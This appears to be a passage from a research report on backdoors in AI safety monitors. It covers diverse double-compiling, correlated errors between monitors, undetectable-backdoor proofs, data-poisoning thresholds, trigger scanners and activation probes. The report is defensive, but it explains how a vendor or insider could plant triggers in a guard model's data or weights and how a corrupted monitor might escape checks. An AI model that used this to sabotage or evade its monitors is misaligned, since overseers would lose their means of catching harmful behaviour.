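Developers can try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor, whose trigger they knew, and then trained the model to ignore it. Installing the known backdoor erased about 56% of the unknown ones in 115 experiments, and the further training removed almost all the rest. They still found traces of the original trigger inside one cleaned model, although it no longer caused the harmful action. When a model had several unknown backdoors, installing the known one erased only about 36% of them.

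### Would a trigger survive classifier training?

These experiments used chatbots and agents. A guard model is trained differently, on many thousands of examples of a single task. It is an open question whether a trigger planted in the base model would survive this training. If it did, one poisoned base model shared by the guard model and the model it monitors could disable both.

One reason to expect a backdoor to survive is that training corrects only the mistakes its examples expose. If the trigger never appears in the 50,000 examples, training has no reason to correct the model's response to it. An attacker could also design the backdoor to change how a classifier labels text, instead of hoping that one meant for a chatbot will carry over. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better, with no sign of levelling off at the sizes they tested.

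On the other hand, backdoors designed to make chatbots obey harmful requests have had trouble surviving ordinary refusal training, and classifier training is much more intensive. It also adjusts the verdict of harmful or harmless, which is the output the backdoor has to control. The drops that Zhan and colleagues measured, from 100% to between 7% and 20%, came from fine-tuning on data unrelated to the trigger.

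The evidence suggests that classifier training greatly weakens a backdoor but doesn't completely remove it, at least if the backdoor wasn't designed to survive it. A developer could test this by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of the base model, running its normal classifier training and counting how often the trigger still changes a verdict. Planting the trigger by fine-tuning would take little compute, but a trigger from pretraining might last longer, and testing that would require pretraining a model, or at least continuing to pretrain one.

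### How far Thompson's argument carries over

Thompson's compiler copies its corruption perfectly, so the tenth generation is as corrupt as the first. A simple model shows how learned corruption can behave differently. Let cₙ be the strength of the corruption in version n. Suppose a fraction r survives retraining and the labels that version n supplies for its successor restore a further fraction s. Then

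cₙ₊₁ = (r + s)cₙ

If r is 0.2 and s is 0.1, less than 3% of the corruption is left after three updates. If r + s equals 1, as it does for Thompson's compiler, the corruption never fades. Real values would differ from one update to the next, but using a monitor to label its successor's data is risky because it adds s to whatever the weights already pass on.

A faded backdoor is also less useful against a monitor than against a coding agent. If a trigger works on 7% of attempts, an attacker needs about 14 tries on average, and the monitor would flag the 13 or so that fail. Failed tries against a coding agent have no consequences for the attacker if nobody is watching the agent.

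Monitors can also inherit unwanted tendencies by accident, without anyone writing an attack like Thompson's. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues then trained more reward models on identical data and found that the difference persisted. Moving a guard model to a new base model could therefore shift its standards even if its training data and labels stayed the same.

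Victims of Thompson's compiler attack could review every line of source code and still need another compiler to be safe. A developer who suspects version 1 of a monitor can return to the original base model and train it on the old and new examples together, which discards anything that went wrong in version 1's weights. This doesn't remove flaws in the base model or flaws introduced through the labels. A monitor that looks new may still derive mostly from the same models as the one it replaces, so the developer needs a record of every model that supplied weights, labels, code or scores for each version.

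## Can an independently built monitor expose a corrupted one?

Programmers who suspect that a compiler carries Thompson's attack can check it with a second compiler, using a method called diverse double-compiling. The method ends by checking whether two files match exactly, so the programmers don't have to find the malicious code. A developer who suspects a monitor can compare it with a second monitor that other people built from other models. But even two honestly built monitors never match exactly, so the developer has to rely on statistics, and the result depends heavily on how independent the two monitors are.

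### Diverse double-compiling

The programmer Henry Spencer posted the idea behind diverse double-compiling in a short message in 1998. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) set out its assumptions, proved that it works and tried it on real compilers.

Suppose the suspect compiler is a program file A, and its developers say they built it from source code s. In the simplest case, they used an older compiler to compile s into a compiler P, then used P to compile s again, which produced A. Someone who wants to check A needs another compiler, T, preferably from a different organisation.

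1. Compile s with T. The result, B = T(s), should be a working copy of the same compiler. As a file it will differ from P and A, because T has its own way of choosing machine instructions.
2. Compile s again, this time with B.
3. Compare the new file, B(s), with A bit for bit.

To explain why these files should match, Wheeler uses a tiny program that prints the sum 2 + 2. Two correct compilers will almost certainly turn it into different files, but both files print 4. In the same way, P and B are different translations of s that behave identically. What a compiler does is write files, so P and B must write the same file when they get the same input:

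B(s) = P(s) = A

If P carries Thompson's attack, P(s) contains the backdoor and B(s) doesn't, so the two outputs don't match. To hide the difference, the attacker would have to corrupt T in a matching way.

The argument assumes that T has no hidden behaviour that affects these two compilations, though T may be slow, or even malicious towards other programs. It also assumes that T interprets the programming language as s requires, including any non-standard features, and that the compiler s describes is deterministic. The checker needs trustworthy machines, a trustworthy comparison tool and genuine copies of A and s. Wheeler recommends first rebuilding A by its original route. If that fails, the checker doesn't control the build conditions, and a later mismatch would be weak evidence that A is corrupted.

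Given these assumptions, a match proves that A always behaves as s specifies. Wheeler found the proof with an automated theorem prover and verified it with a separate program. Another proof shows that an honestly built A will always match, so a mismatch means at least one assumption is false.

As with a reproducible build, a match doesn't prove that the source s is harmless. People still have to read it, which is much easier than reading machine instructions. A match also covers only one release. Wheeler warns of a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds malicious code to one version's source and removes it from the next. The next version can still be corrupt, because the bad version compiled it. The safest defence is to repeat the check for every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

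### Tests on real compilers

Wheeler tested the method on a small C compiler called tcc, two small Lisp compilers, and the C compiler in the widely used GCC collection.

The tcc files didn't match at first. One cause was a bug in how tcc handled certain 8-bit numbers. The other was that tcc stored some constants in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, leaving random data in the last two. After Wheeler worked around both problems, the files were identical.

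One of the Lisp compilers was correct and the other contained a deliberate attack, but both compiled an ordinary test program correctly and could reproduce themselves from the clean source code. Diverse double-compiling confirmed the correct compiler and exposed the corrupted one. The list of differences led directly to code that looked for a login program.

For GCC, Wheeler used Intel's compiler as T. Both builds had to use a folder with the same name, because GCC copied the name into the finished program. The files still differed, and Wheeler took a long time to discover that GCC's build process was reusing a library it should have rebuilt. Once Wheeler corrected this, the files matched exactly. None of the mismatches in tcc or GCC came from an attack, so a developer who finds one has to investigate before concluding that it did.

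With only two compilers, a mismatch also doesn't show which one is corrupt. Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, extended the method to more than two. Skrimstad planted a self-replicating attack in a Go compiler, and a check with three compilers detected the attack and identified the compiler that had inserted it.

### Why the proof fails for training

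The proof works because the source code specifies exactly what the compiler must write for any input. Training data is much less specific. Version 2's 50,000 examples give the right verdicts for 50,000 requests, and the training process determines the verdicts for all others. Two honest teams that train a guard model on the same examples in a different order will get models that disagree on some borderline requests, even though both teams followed the recipe.

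Suppose the developer suspects the model that labelled 20,000 of the examples and replaces it with an independent one. The new model will disagree with the old one on some labels even if neither is corrupted, and training on the new labels will produce a different guard model. No second step removes this difference. If the new guard model relabelled the examples and the developer trained again, the result would be yet another set of labels and another guard model. A second compilation removes the differences between two compilers because both have to follow the source code s exactly, whereas labelling guidelines leave room for judgement.

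Part of the method still works. Training software is ordinary code, so a developer can double-compile the compilers that build it if a suitable second compiler exists. If the training arithmetic is reproducible bit for bit, as Open-1B's was, someone can also replay the run on another manufacturer's hardware. A match would rule out a corrupted chip or compiler, unless both systems had the same corruption. But both checks rely on the original labels and starting weights, because a developer who replaced the labelling model or the base model with an independent one could not expect a match.

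The developer can still compare the two labelling models statistically, and, as with the vendor's labels, it helps to sort the disagreements by topic. Suppose that when neither model is corrupted, they disagree on 8% of the 20,000 examples, or 1,600. If the original model had falsely marked 60 examples about one product as harmless, the total would rise by only about 50, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation of about 38. But if 400 of the examples concern that product, the developer would find about 82 disagreements among them instead of the expected 32 or so. People would then have to decide which model is right.

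### Comparing several training runs

Two methods come closer to double-compiling a trained model. Both measure the distance between models instead of requiring an exact match, and both need several models to establish how far apart uncorrupted ones usually are.

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a client who pays cloud companies to train a model and can't see what their servers do. The client has several companies run the same stretch of training with the same starting weights and data. Honest servers should return similar models, while a server that inserts a backdoor should return one further from the rest. The client measures the distance between every pair of models, finds the tightest group of distances, and tests whether the main server's distances belong to it.

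In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used eight honest servers and eight dishonest ones, each with a different backdoor. Across 15 set-ups, they classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and mistook one honest server for a dishonest one. The method assumes that dishonest servers don't cooperate or share a backdoor, and it needed about six honest servers to work reliably. Most of the tests used small image classifiers. In the one language test, which used a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic, three honest and two dishonest servers were enough for the method to identify all five correctly. The preferred distance measure works only for classifiers, so it can be used on guard models but not on judges that write out their reasoning.

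When Jia and colleagues compared models' weights directly, a dishonest server could insert a backdoor and still keep its weights close to those of the honest servers. The backdoor was harder to hide when they compared the models' behaviour. This is another reason to be wary of proof-of-learning, which compares weights.

The method checks only what the servers did. When Jia and colleagues started from weights that already contained a backdoor, it correctly cleared the honest servers. It would therefore miss a backdoor in version 1 or false labels in the dataset, as an exact replay would.

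Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a training service. The authority orders a model from a dataset and recipe that it knows. On its own machines it trains a pool of reference models, 14 of them clean and 14 with backdoors. It then gives each model θ a score,

s(θ) = median distance from θ to the clean models

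and chooses the threshold that best separates the clean models in the pool from the others. If the service's model scores above the threshold, the authority concludes that it has a backdoor.

The backdoors in these experiments responded to a whole category of unrelated pictures. One model, for example, labelled fruit and vegetables as horses. This is closer to a monitor with a blind spot for an entire subject than to one that reacts to a single code word. Berta and colleagues measured success as

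J = share of backdoored models caught + share of clean models cleared − 1

so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. With ordinary training, the best settings reached 0.86 on two image tasks, or 26 of 28 models classified correctly. They reached 1 when the authority ordered adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately distorted inputs. In a harder test, some of the backdoored models came from a provider who knew the method and tried to defeat it. The best J was then 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180.

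These results all come from image classifiers, and they depended on which inputs the authority used to compare the models. On a face recognition task, the inputs that worked best against a provider who knew the method gave a J of only 0.07, while the original training images gave 0.71. A developer would have to choose the inputs without knowing what kind of backdoor to expect.

Berta and colleagues estimate the cost at about a hundred times that of training one model. That would be too expensive for a frontier model, but for version 2 it would come to about $750, at two and a half GPU-hours per run and $3 per GPU-hour. The bigger obstacle is that the authority needs clean training data. If the labelling model is corrupt, any reference model trained on its 20,000 labels may have the same flaw.

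The developer could instead train the reference models on labels from several other models and groups of annotators. The distances between the reference models would show how much guard models vary with the choice of honest labeller, and the developer could check whether version 2 falls outside that range. Neither paper tested this, and honest differences in labelling might be large enough to hide a small amount of sabotage.

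### How often two monitors miss the same thing

A developer could also run a second monitor alongside version 2 and have people examine the cases where the two monitors disagree. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, 0.25% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 5% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing.

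Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the monitors' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 5%, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Missed by both, out of 10,000 harmful requests | Share of version 2's misses that the second monitor catches |
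|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 215 | 57% |
| 1 | 500 | 0% |

Engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately built systems fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the finished versions is supposed to cancel out their individual mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions written independently from one specification. According to Wheeler, the experiment used a million test inputs, equivalent to about twenty years of use, and when one version failed on an input, others were more likely to fail on it too. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) noted that the individual versions were extremely reliable, so careless programming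 doesn't explain the result. Wheeler suggests that some parts of a specification may be harder for everyone.

Wheeler argues that this finding doesn't undermine diverse double-compiling, because the two compilers have to agree on only one input, the compiler's own source code, and an honest compiler is extremely unlikely to reproduce a backdoor by accident. But a monitor has to judge millions of different requests, many of them unclear, so Knight and Leveson's result applies to it directly.

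Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different developers, which suggests that a more accurate second monitor may be less independent of the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

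Different AI models' errors can be much more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Adding more monitors helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

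k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so some of these answers are debatable, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

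The average correlation between pairs of models can also make a group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covered 67 frontier models and found that on open-ended tasks, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

Choosing a second monitor from another model family helps, but how much is unclear. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 open models to recognise true and false statements. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two probes' errors fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models in different families. The share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The researchers conclude that mixing families barely reduces shared errors.

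That conclusion may be too pessimistic for accurate monitors. These probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so they would have shared many errors even if those errors were independent. When two monitors each miss only 5% of harmful requests, they miss the same ones mainly because their errors are correlated. If that correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, the number of requests missed by both would drop from about 196 to 149 per 10,000 harmful requests, or by roughly a quarter.

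Reading activations doesn't guarantee independence either. In the same study, pairs of probes shared fewer errors than pairs of models answering in text, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the models answering in text.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same statement with "smaller". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. A developer could test judges this way by asking whether answer X is better than answer Y and then whether Y is better than X. But a deliberately planted bias towards X would usually produce consistent answers, so this test would miss it.

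Even if the two monitors tend to make the same unintended mistakes, the second can still expose a blind spot planted in version 2. If the saboteur didn't consider the second monitor when choosing the subject, that monitor should still catch about 95% of the harmful requests there, unless it is also weak on that subject. The danger is greater if the saboteur can study the second monitor and choose a subject where it is already weak, or has access to both monitors.

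### Testing for shared ancestry

Two monitors from different companies may be built from the same base model, and a supplier may not disclose this. If the developer has both sets of weights and the models have the same architecture, it can check by calculating the correlation between corresponding weights. For two unrelated lists of N random numbers, the correlation is usually within about 1/√N of zero. For a layer with 16 million weights, that is 0.00025, so even a correlation of 0.01 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A lightly fine-tuned copy usually has a correlation close to 1 with the original.

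Someone can hide that two models are related by reordering one model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but scrambles its list of weights. The tester should align the units before comparing weights. Training may also give unrelated models some common structure, so it is best to compare the result with results from pairs known to be unrelated.

When only the models' answers are available, the test needs inputs on which unrelated models would differ. Berta and colleagues describe IPGuard, a method Cao and colleagues designed to detect stolen models. IPGuard selects inputs close to one model's decision boundary, where a small change would flip the label, and checks whether the other model gives the same labels. Cao and colleagues found that merely starting training from different random weights moves the boundary a great deal. A high rate of matching labels therefore suggests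 that one model came from the other.

The developer can turn this into a statistical test by measuring how often 99 unrelated models agree with version 2 on the same inputs. If the second monitor is also unrelated, it has a 1% chance of agreeing with version 2 more often than all 99 do.

Shared mistakes can also suggest that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong, differing on only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. This test is useless for a guard model with only two possible labels, because two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. The developer would have to compare which requests the models get wrong, or how their scores vary.

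These tests can wrongly suggest that two models are related, and they can also miss a real connection. Berta and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues showing that one method for detecting stolen models wrongly flags an independent model as stolen if its training data is similar. A developer looking for an independent monitor should still take such a result seriously, because similar data can lead to similar mistakes. Extensive retraining may remove the signs of a common origin, and two models with unrelated weights may still have learned from the same third model's labels or picked up its traits through subliminal learning. The developer should use these tests to check a supplier's records, not to replace them.

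### Using a second monitor to check version 2

A compiler used only to check another can be slow and lack most features. Wheeler suggests keeping it secret so that attackers can't prepare for it. Similarly, a second monitor used only for checking can be too expensive for everyday traffic, since it runs only when the developer updates version 2. It should have a different base model and different annotators from version 2, and the people who train version 2 should have no access to it.

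The developer should have people examine disagreements between monitors rather than settle them by majority vote. In the Colombian law tests, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them.

Suppose the developer runs version 2 and the second monitor on a million recent requests. Each flags 1,000, and 600 of those are the same requests. Reviewers can read the 400 that only the second monitor flagged and sort them by subject. Most will probably be borderline cases or false alarms. To find out what the update changed, the developer can run version 1 on the same requests. If the second monitor flagged 70 requests about a product that version 2 let through, but only 10 that version 1 let through, the new training data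 for that product needs investigation. If both versions let all 70 through, the problem may predate the update, or the second monitor may be too strict.

As Wheeler advises for compilers, the developer should repeat the comparison for every release, because version 3 could inherit a blind spot from version 2 even if its own training data is clean.

The second monitor will eventually need an update too, because new kinds of misuse will appear. The developer should not use version 2's verdicts to label the new training data, since that could give the second monitor the blind spots it is supposed to find.

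## Can testing or inspection rule out a hidden trigger?

The data vendor in the running example could plant a backdoor in version 2, and version 2 might still pass every check described so far. The weights would match the approved hash, a replay would reproduce them exactly, and a second monitor would expose the backdoor only if someone sent both monitors a request containing the trigger. The developer can also search for a backdoor by running version 2 on many inputs or by examining its weights and activations. These methods find many ordinary backdoors, but they can't show that a model has none. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical method can show this, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

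### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers send version 2 a random sample of 3,000 recent requests and it labels them all correctly. They can be 95% confident that its error rate on such requests is below about 0.1%, because a monitor with an error rate of 0.1% or more would have at most about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of a perfect score. In general, n tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n. A monitor that handles a million requests daily could stay within the 0.1% limit and still make almost a thousand mistakes a day.

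The limit also applies only to requests like those in the sample. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but random checks won't reveal how it treats rare applications that the seller had in mind.

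Testers cannot feasibly guess a trigger that is long enough. If the trigger is three tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. Methods such as trying every possible key don't count as efficient because they would take impossibly long.

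Testers can have two levels of access. A black-box tester can send the classifier any input and see the answer. A white-box tester also has the weights and the training data.

Their black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most of modern cryptography also needs. The attacker adds a component to an ordinary classifier h that checks part of each input for a digital signature. The new classifier's answer to an input x is

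- the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
- h(x), otherwise

Testers can't forge a signature, so they will never find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Having the weights doesn't help them find one, though it may reveal the extra component. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the component easy to discover this way. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, whose main drawback was the heavy computation needed to check signatures. A developer who knows what architecture a guard model should have would probably notice both the extra component and the heavy computation.

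The white-box theorems are much stronger but cover only two simple types of network. Each has a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, while training adjusts only what comes after it. In the first type, called Random Fourier Features, each hidden unit computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. The classifier multiplies each unit's output by a learned weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on the sign of the total.

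The attacker chooses a secret key k and draws every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle:

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every unit changes sign, so the total does too, and the verdict flips. To anyone who doesn't know k, the lists g look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the difference would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The theorem for the second type of network, random ReLU networks, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

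In both constructions the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could demand proof that every training step was correct and still receive a backdoored model.

These backdoors also have weaknesses. Someone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get k, then flip the verdict on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, people without the key can find changes that fool the classifier at least as effectively as the key does. The key therefore gives the attacker less of an advantage than the theorem might suggest.

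### From theorems to working models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the white-box result to any training method, provided that whoever trains the network then obfuscates it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how, and companies might want it to protect their trade secrets. The construction needs a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their work purely theoretical. A developer can avoid this risk by refusing to use an obfuscated monitor.

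| Models covered | What the tester can see | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier Features, one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks, one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Finding a planted clique is hard |
| Any network obfuscated after training | Architecture and weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

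*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) implements the lattice-based backdoor with two standard Python libraries. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key changed 87% of the backdoored classifier's verdicts, while a random false key changed 49%, about what chance would produce. Correcting one parameter raised the real key's share to over 99%. None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one.

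This shows that an attacker doesn't need special cryptographic software. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, because the tests were general-purpose and didn't adapt to earlier results. Collins and colleagues also warn that their models, with at most 128 input values, may be too small for the underlying lattice problem to be hard.

Other work covers networks closer to the ones people use. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in deep networks that begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input. The backdoor lets the attacker take an input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored weights from weights without a backdoor.

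In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoored ordinary trained image classifiers by editing some of the weights and hiding the edits under random noise. Three existing detectors scored 0.12 on average, where guessing gives 0. Their proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has similar noise in its weights, but Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce models with such noise. Eggen and colleagues planted a backdoor in similar classifiers without relying on this comparison, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

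None of these white-box proofs covers a guard model that a developer has fine-tuned from a language model in the usual way, without obfuscating it. Nobody has proved that inspection can rule out a hidden trigger in such a model either, so the lack of a proof doesn't show that guard models are safe.

### Random seeds that nobody can choose

An exact replay would expose several of these attacks without anyone having to recognise a backdoor. If someone added a signature check to version 2 or edited its weights after training, rerunning the declared recipe would produce a different file. Replay would miss the attack if the attacker tampered only with the random numbers and declared them as part of the recipe, because the second team would use the same tampered numbers.

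Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they came from an honest source, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest. A developer can get the same protection from a public source of randomness, such as a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times.

1. The developer publishes a hash R of the complete recipe, including the data, the starting weights, the training code and the random number generator.
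2. It names a public random number r that will appear later, for example at noon the next day.
3. It trains with the seed H(r ‖ R), the hash of the two values joined together.
4. A second team replays the training with the same seed.

An insider can't predict r before the recipe is fixed or change the recipe once r is known. The insider therefore has no opportunity to hide a key in the random numbers, so the developer doesn't have to detect one.

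An insider might still train version 2 many times, keep the run they like best and claim that the others crashed. With 1,000 attempts, the insider could expect to get a property that arises by chance once in 1,000 runs. This might be enough to make the monitor lenient on one chosen borderline request. It would not produce the lattice-based backdoor, which in the Collins experiment had to satisfy a condition on about 1,200 hidden units at once. The developer should nevertheless record every attempt and derive a new seed for each one from r and the attempt's number.

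When version 2 is fine-tuned, the seed mainly determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layers. The other weights come from version 1, which was itself built on a base model that another company may have trained with a seed it chose. The countermeasure therefore protects only training runs that the developer controls and that someone can replay.

### How little poison is enough

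Even if the recipe and the seed are fixed, a saboteur can still tamper with the training data. The figure of 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch on data that included documents teaching the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

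They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to version 2's situation. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw and hardly at all on their share of the data. So an insider's 200 undeclared examples would not become harmless just because version 2 also learns from 50,000 honest ones.

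Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors introduced during pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive a commercial chatbot's full safety training.

Poisoned training data can also plant backdoors in monitors, as *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments with judges and guard models.

A guard model's training data is small enough for people to read a useful share of it. If 200 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 750 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reviewer would have to read almost two million documents to have the same chance with Souly and colleagues' largest training set. But the reviewer may not recognize a poisoned example. Like the vendor's false labels, it may look like an annotator's mistake, and the trigger may be an ordinary phrase.

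Software can help once someone suspects a problem. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes an experiment that compared a model's internal features before and after an attacker's fine-tuning, then used the differences to rank the training examples. The ranking scored 0.946, where 1 would mean that every poisoned example ranked above every clean one. The experiment was deliberately simple, and real data could be much harder to sort.

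### What trigger scanners find

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on three common signs of a backdoor. First, the model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. Second, the model tends to memorise the poisoned examples and can repeat parts of them when prompted with only the markers that normally structure a chat. Third, parts of the trigger often work as well as the whole. The scanner collects memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs.

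*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, even a scanner with a false alarm rate of 21% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

The scanner missed 5 of the 41, or about an eighth. If the developer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that version 2 contains a backdoor of this type, a clean scan reduces that chance to about 1 in 800. This is useful, but the scan provides little evidence about other types of backdoor. Microsoft reports that the scanner has more difficulty with triggers that lead to varied responses, and doesn't consider the scanner a complete defence.

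It may also work less well on guard models. Their training often rewards only the correct label, so they are less likely to memorise the text of each example. A sudden jump in confidence is suspicious when a chatbot is writing a poem, but a guard model labels most requests with high confidence anyway.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests another scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The scanner's inventors first let the suspect model write freely 512 times, to see whether memorised text would reveal the backdoor, as Microsoft's method assumes. Only one of the 512 texts was related to the backdoor. That text stood out clearly when they compared the suspect model's activations with those of a second model trained to match it.

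The evidence is mixed on whether a backdoor needs its exact trigger. Microsoft found that a single token from the trigger is enough in some models, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different words can also activate a backdoor. But in the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor. Testing for single tokens is quick enough to do anyway. A developer can add each of 50,000 tokens in turn to a request that version 2 correctly flags, and check whether any changes the verdict. At a thousand tests a second, this takes less than a minute per request.

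### Probes and blind audits

An activation probe can look for a backdoor becoming active without anyone having to find the trigger first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on chatbots with planted backdoors. Their simple probes recognised triggered prompts even though the data used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random normal one, was above 99%.

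A probe with a score this high can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If one request in a million contains the trigger, reviewers will see about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

Probes can also measure the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a Latin phrase causes a switch from English to French. Probes for language kept classifying the text as English through the middle and late layers, because the signal for the switch travelled separately from the model's normal representation of language. In the pruning study's chatbots, triggers made the internal representations of harmful requests much like those of harmless ones. This gives some reason to doubt that a backdoored guard model would still recognise a harmful request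 internally while calling it harmless.

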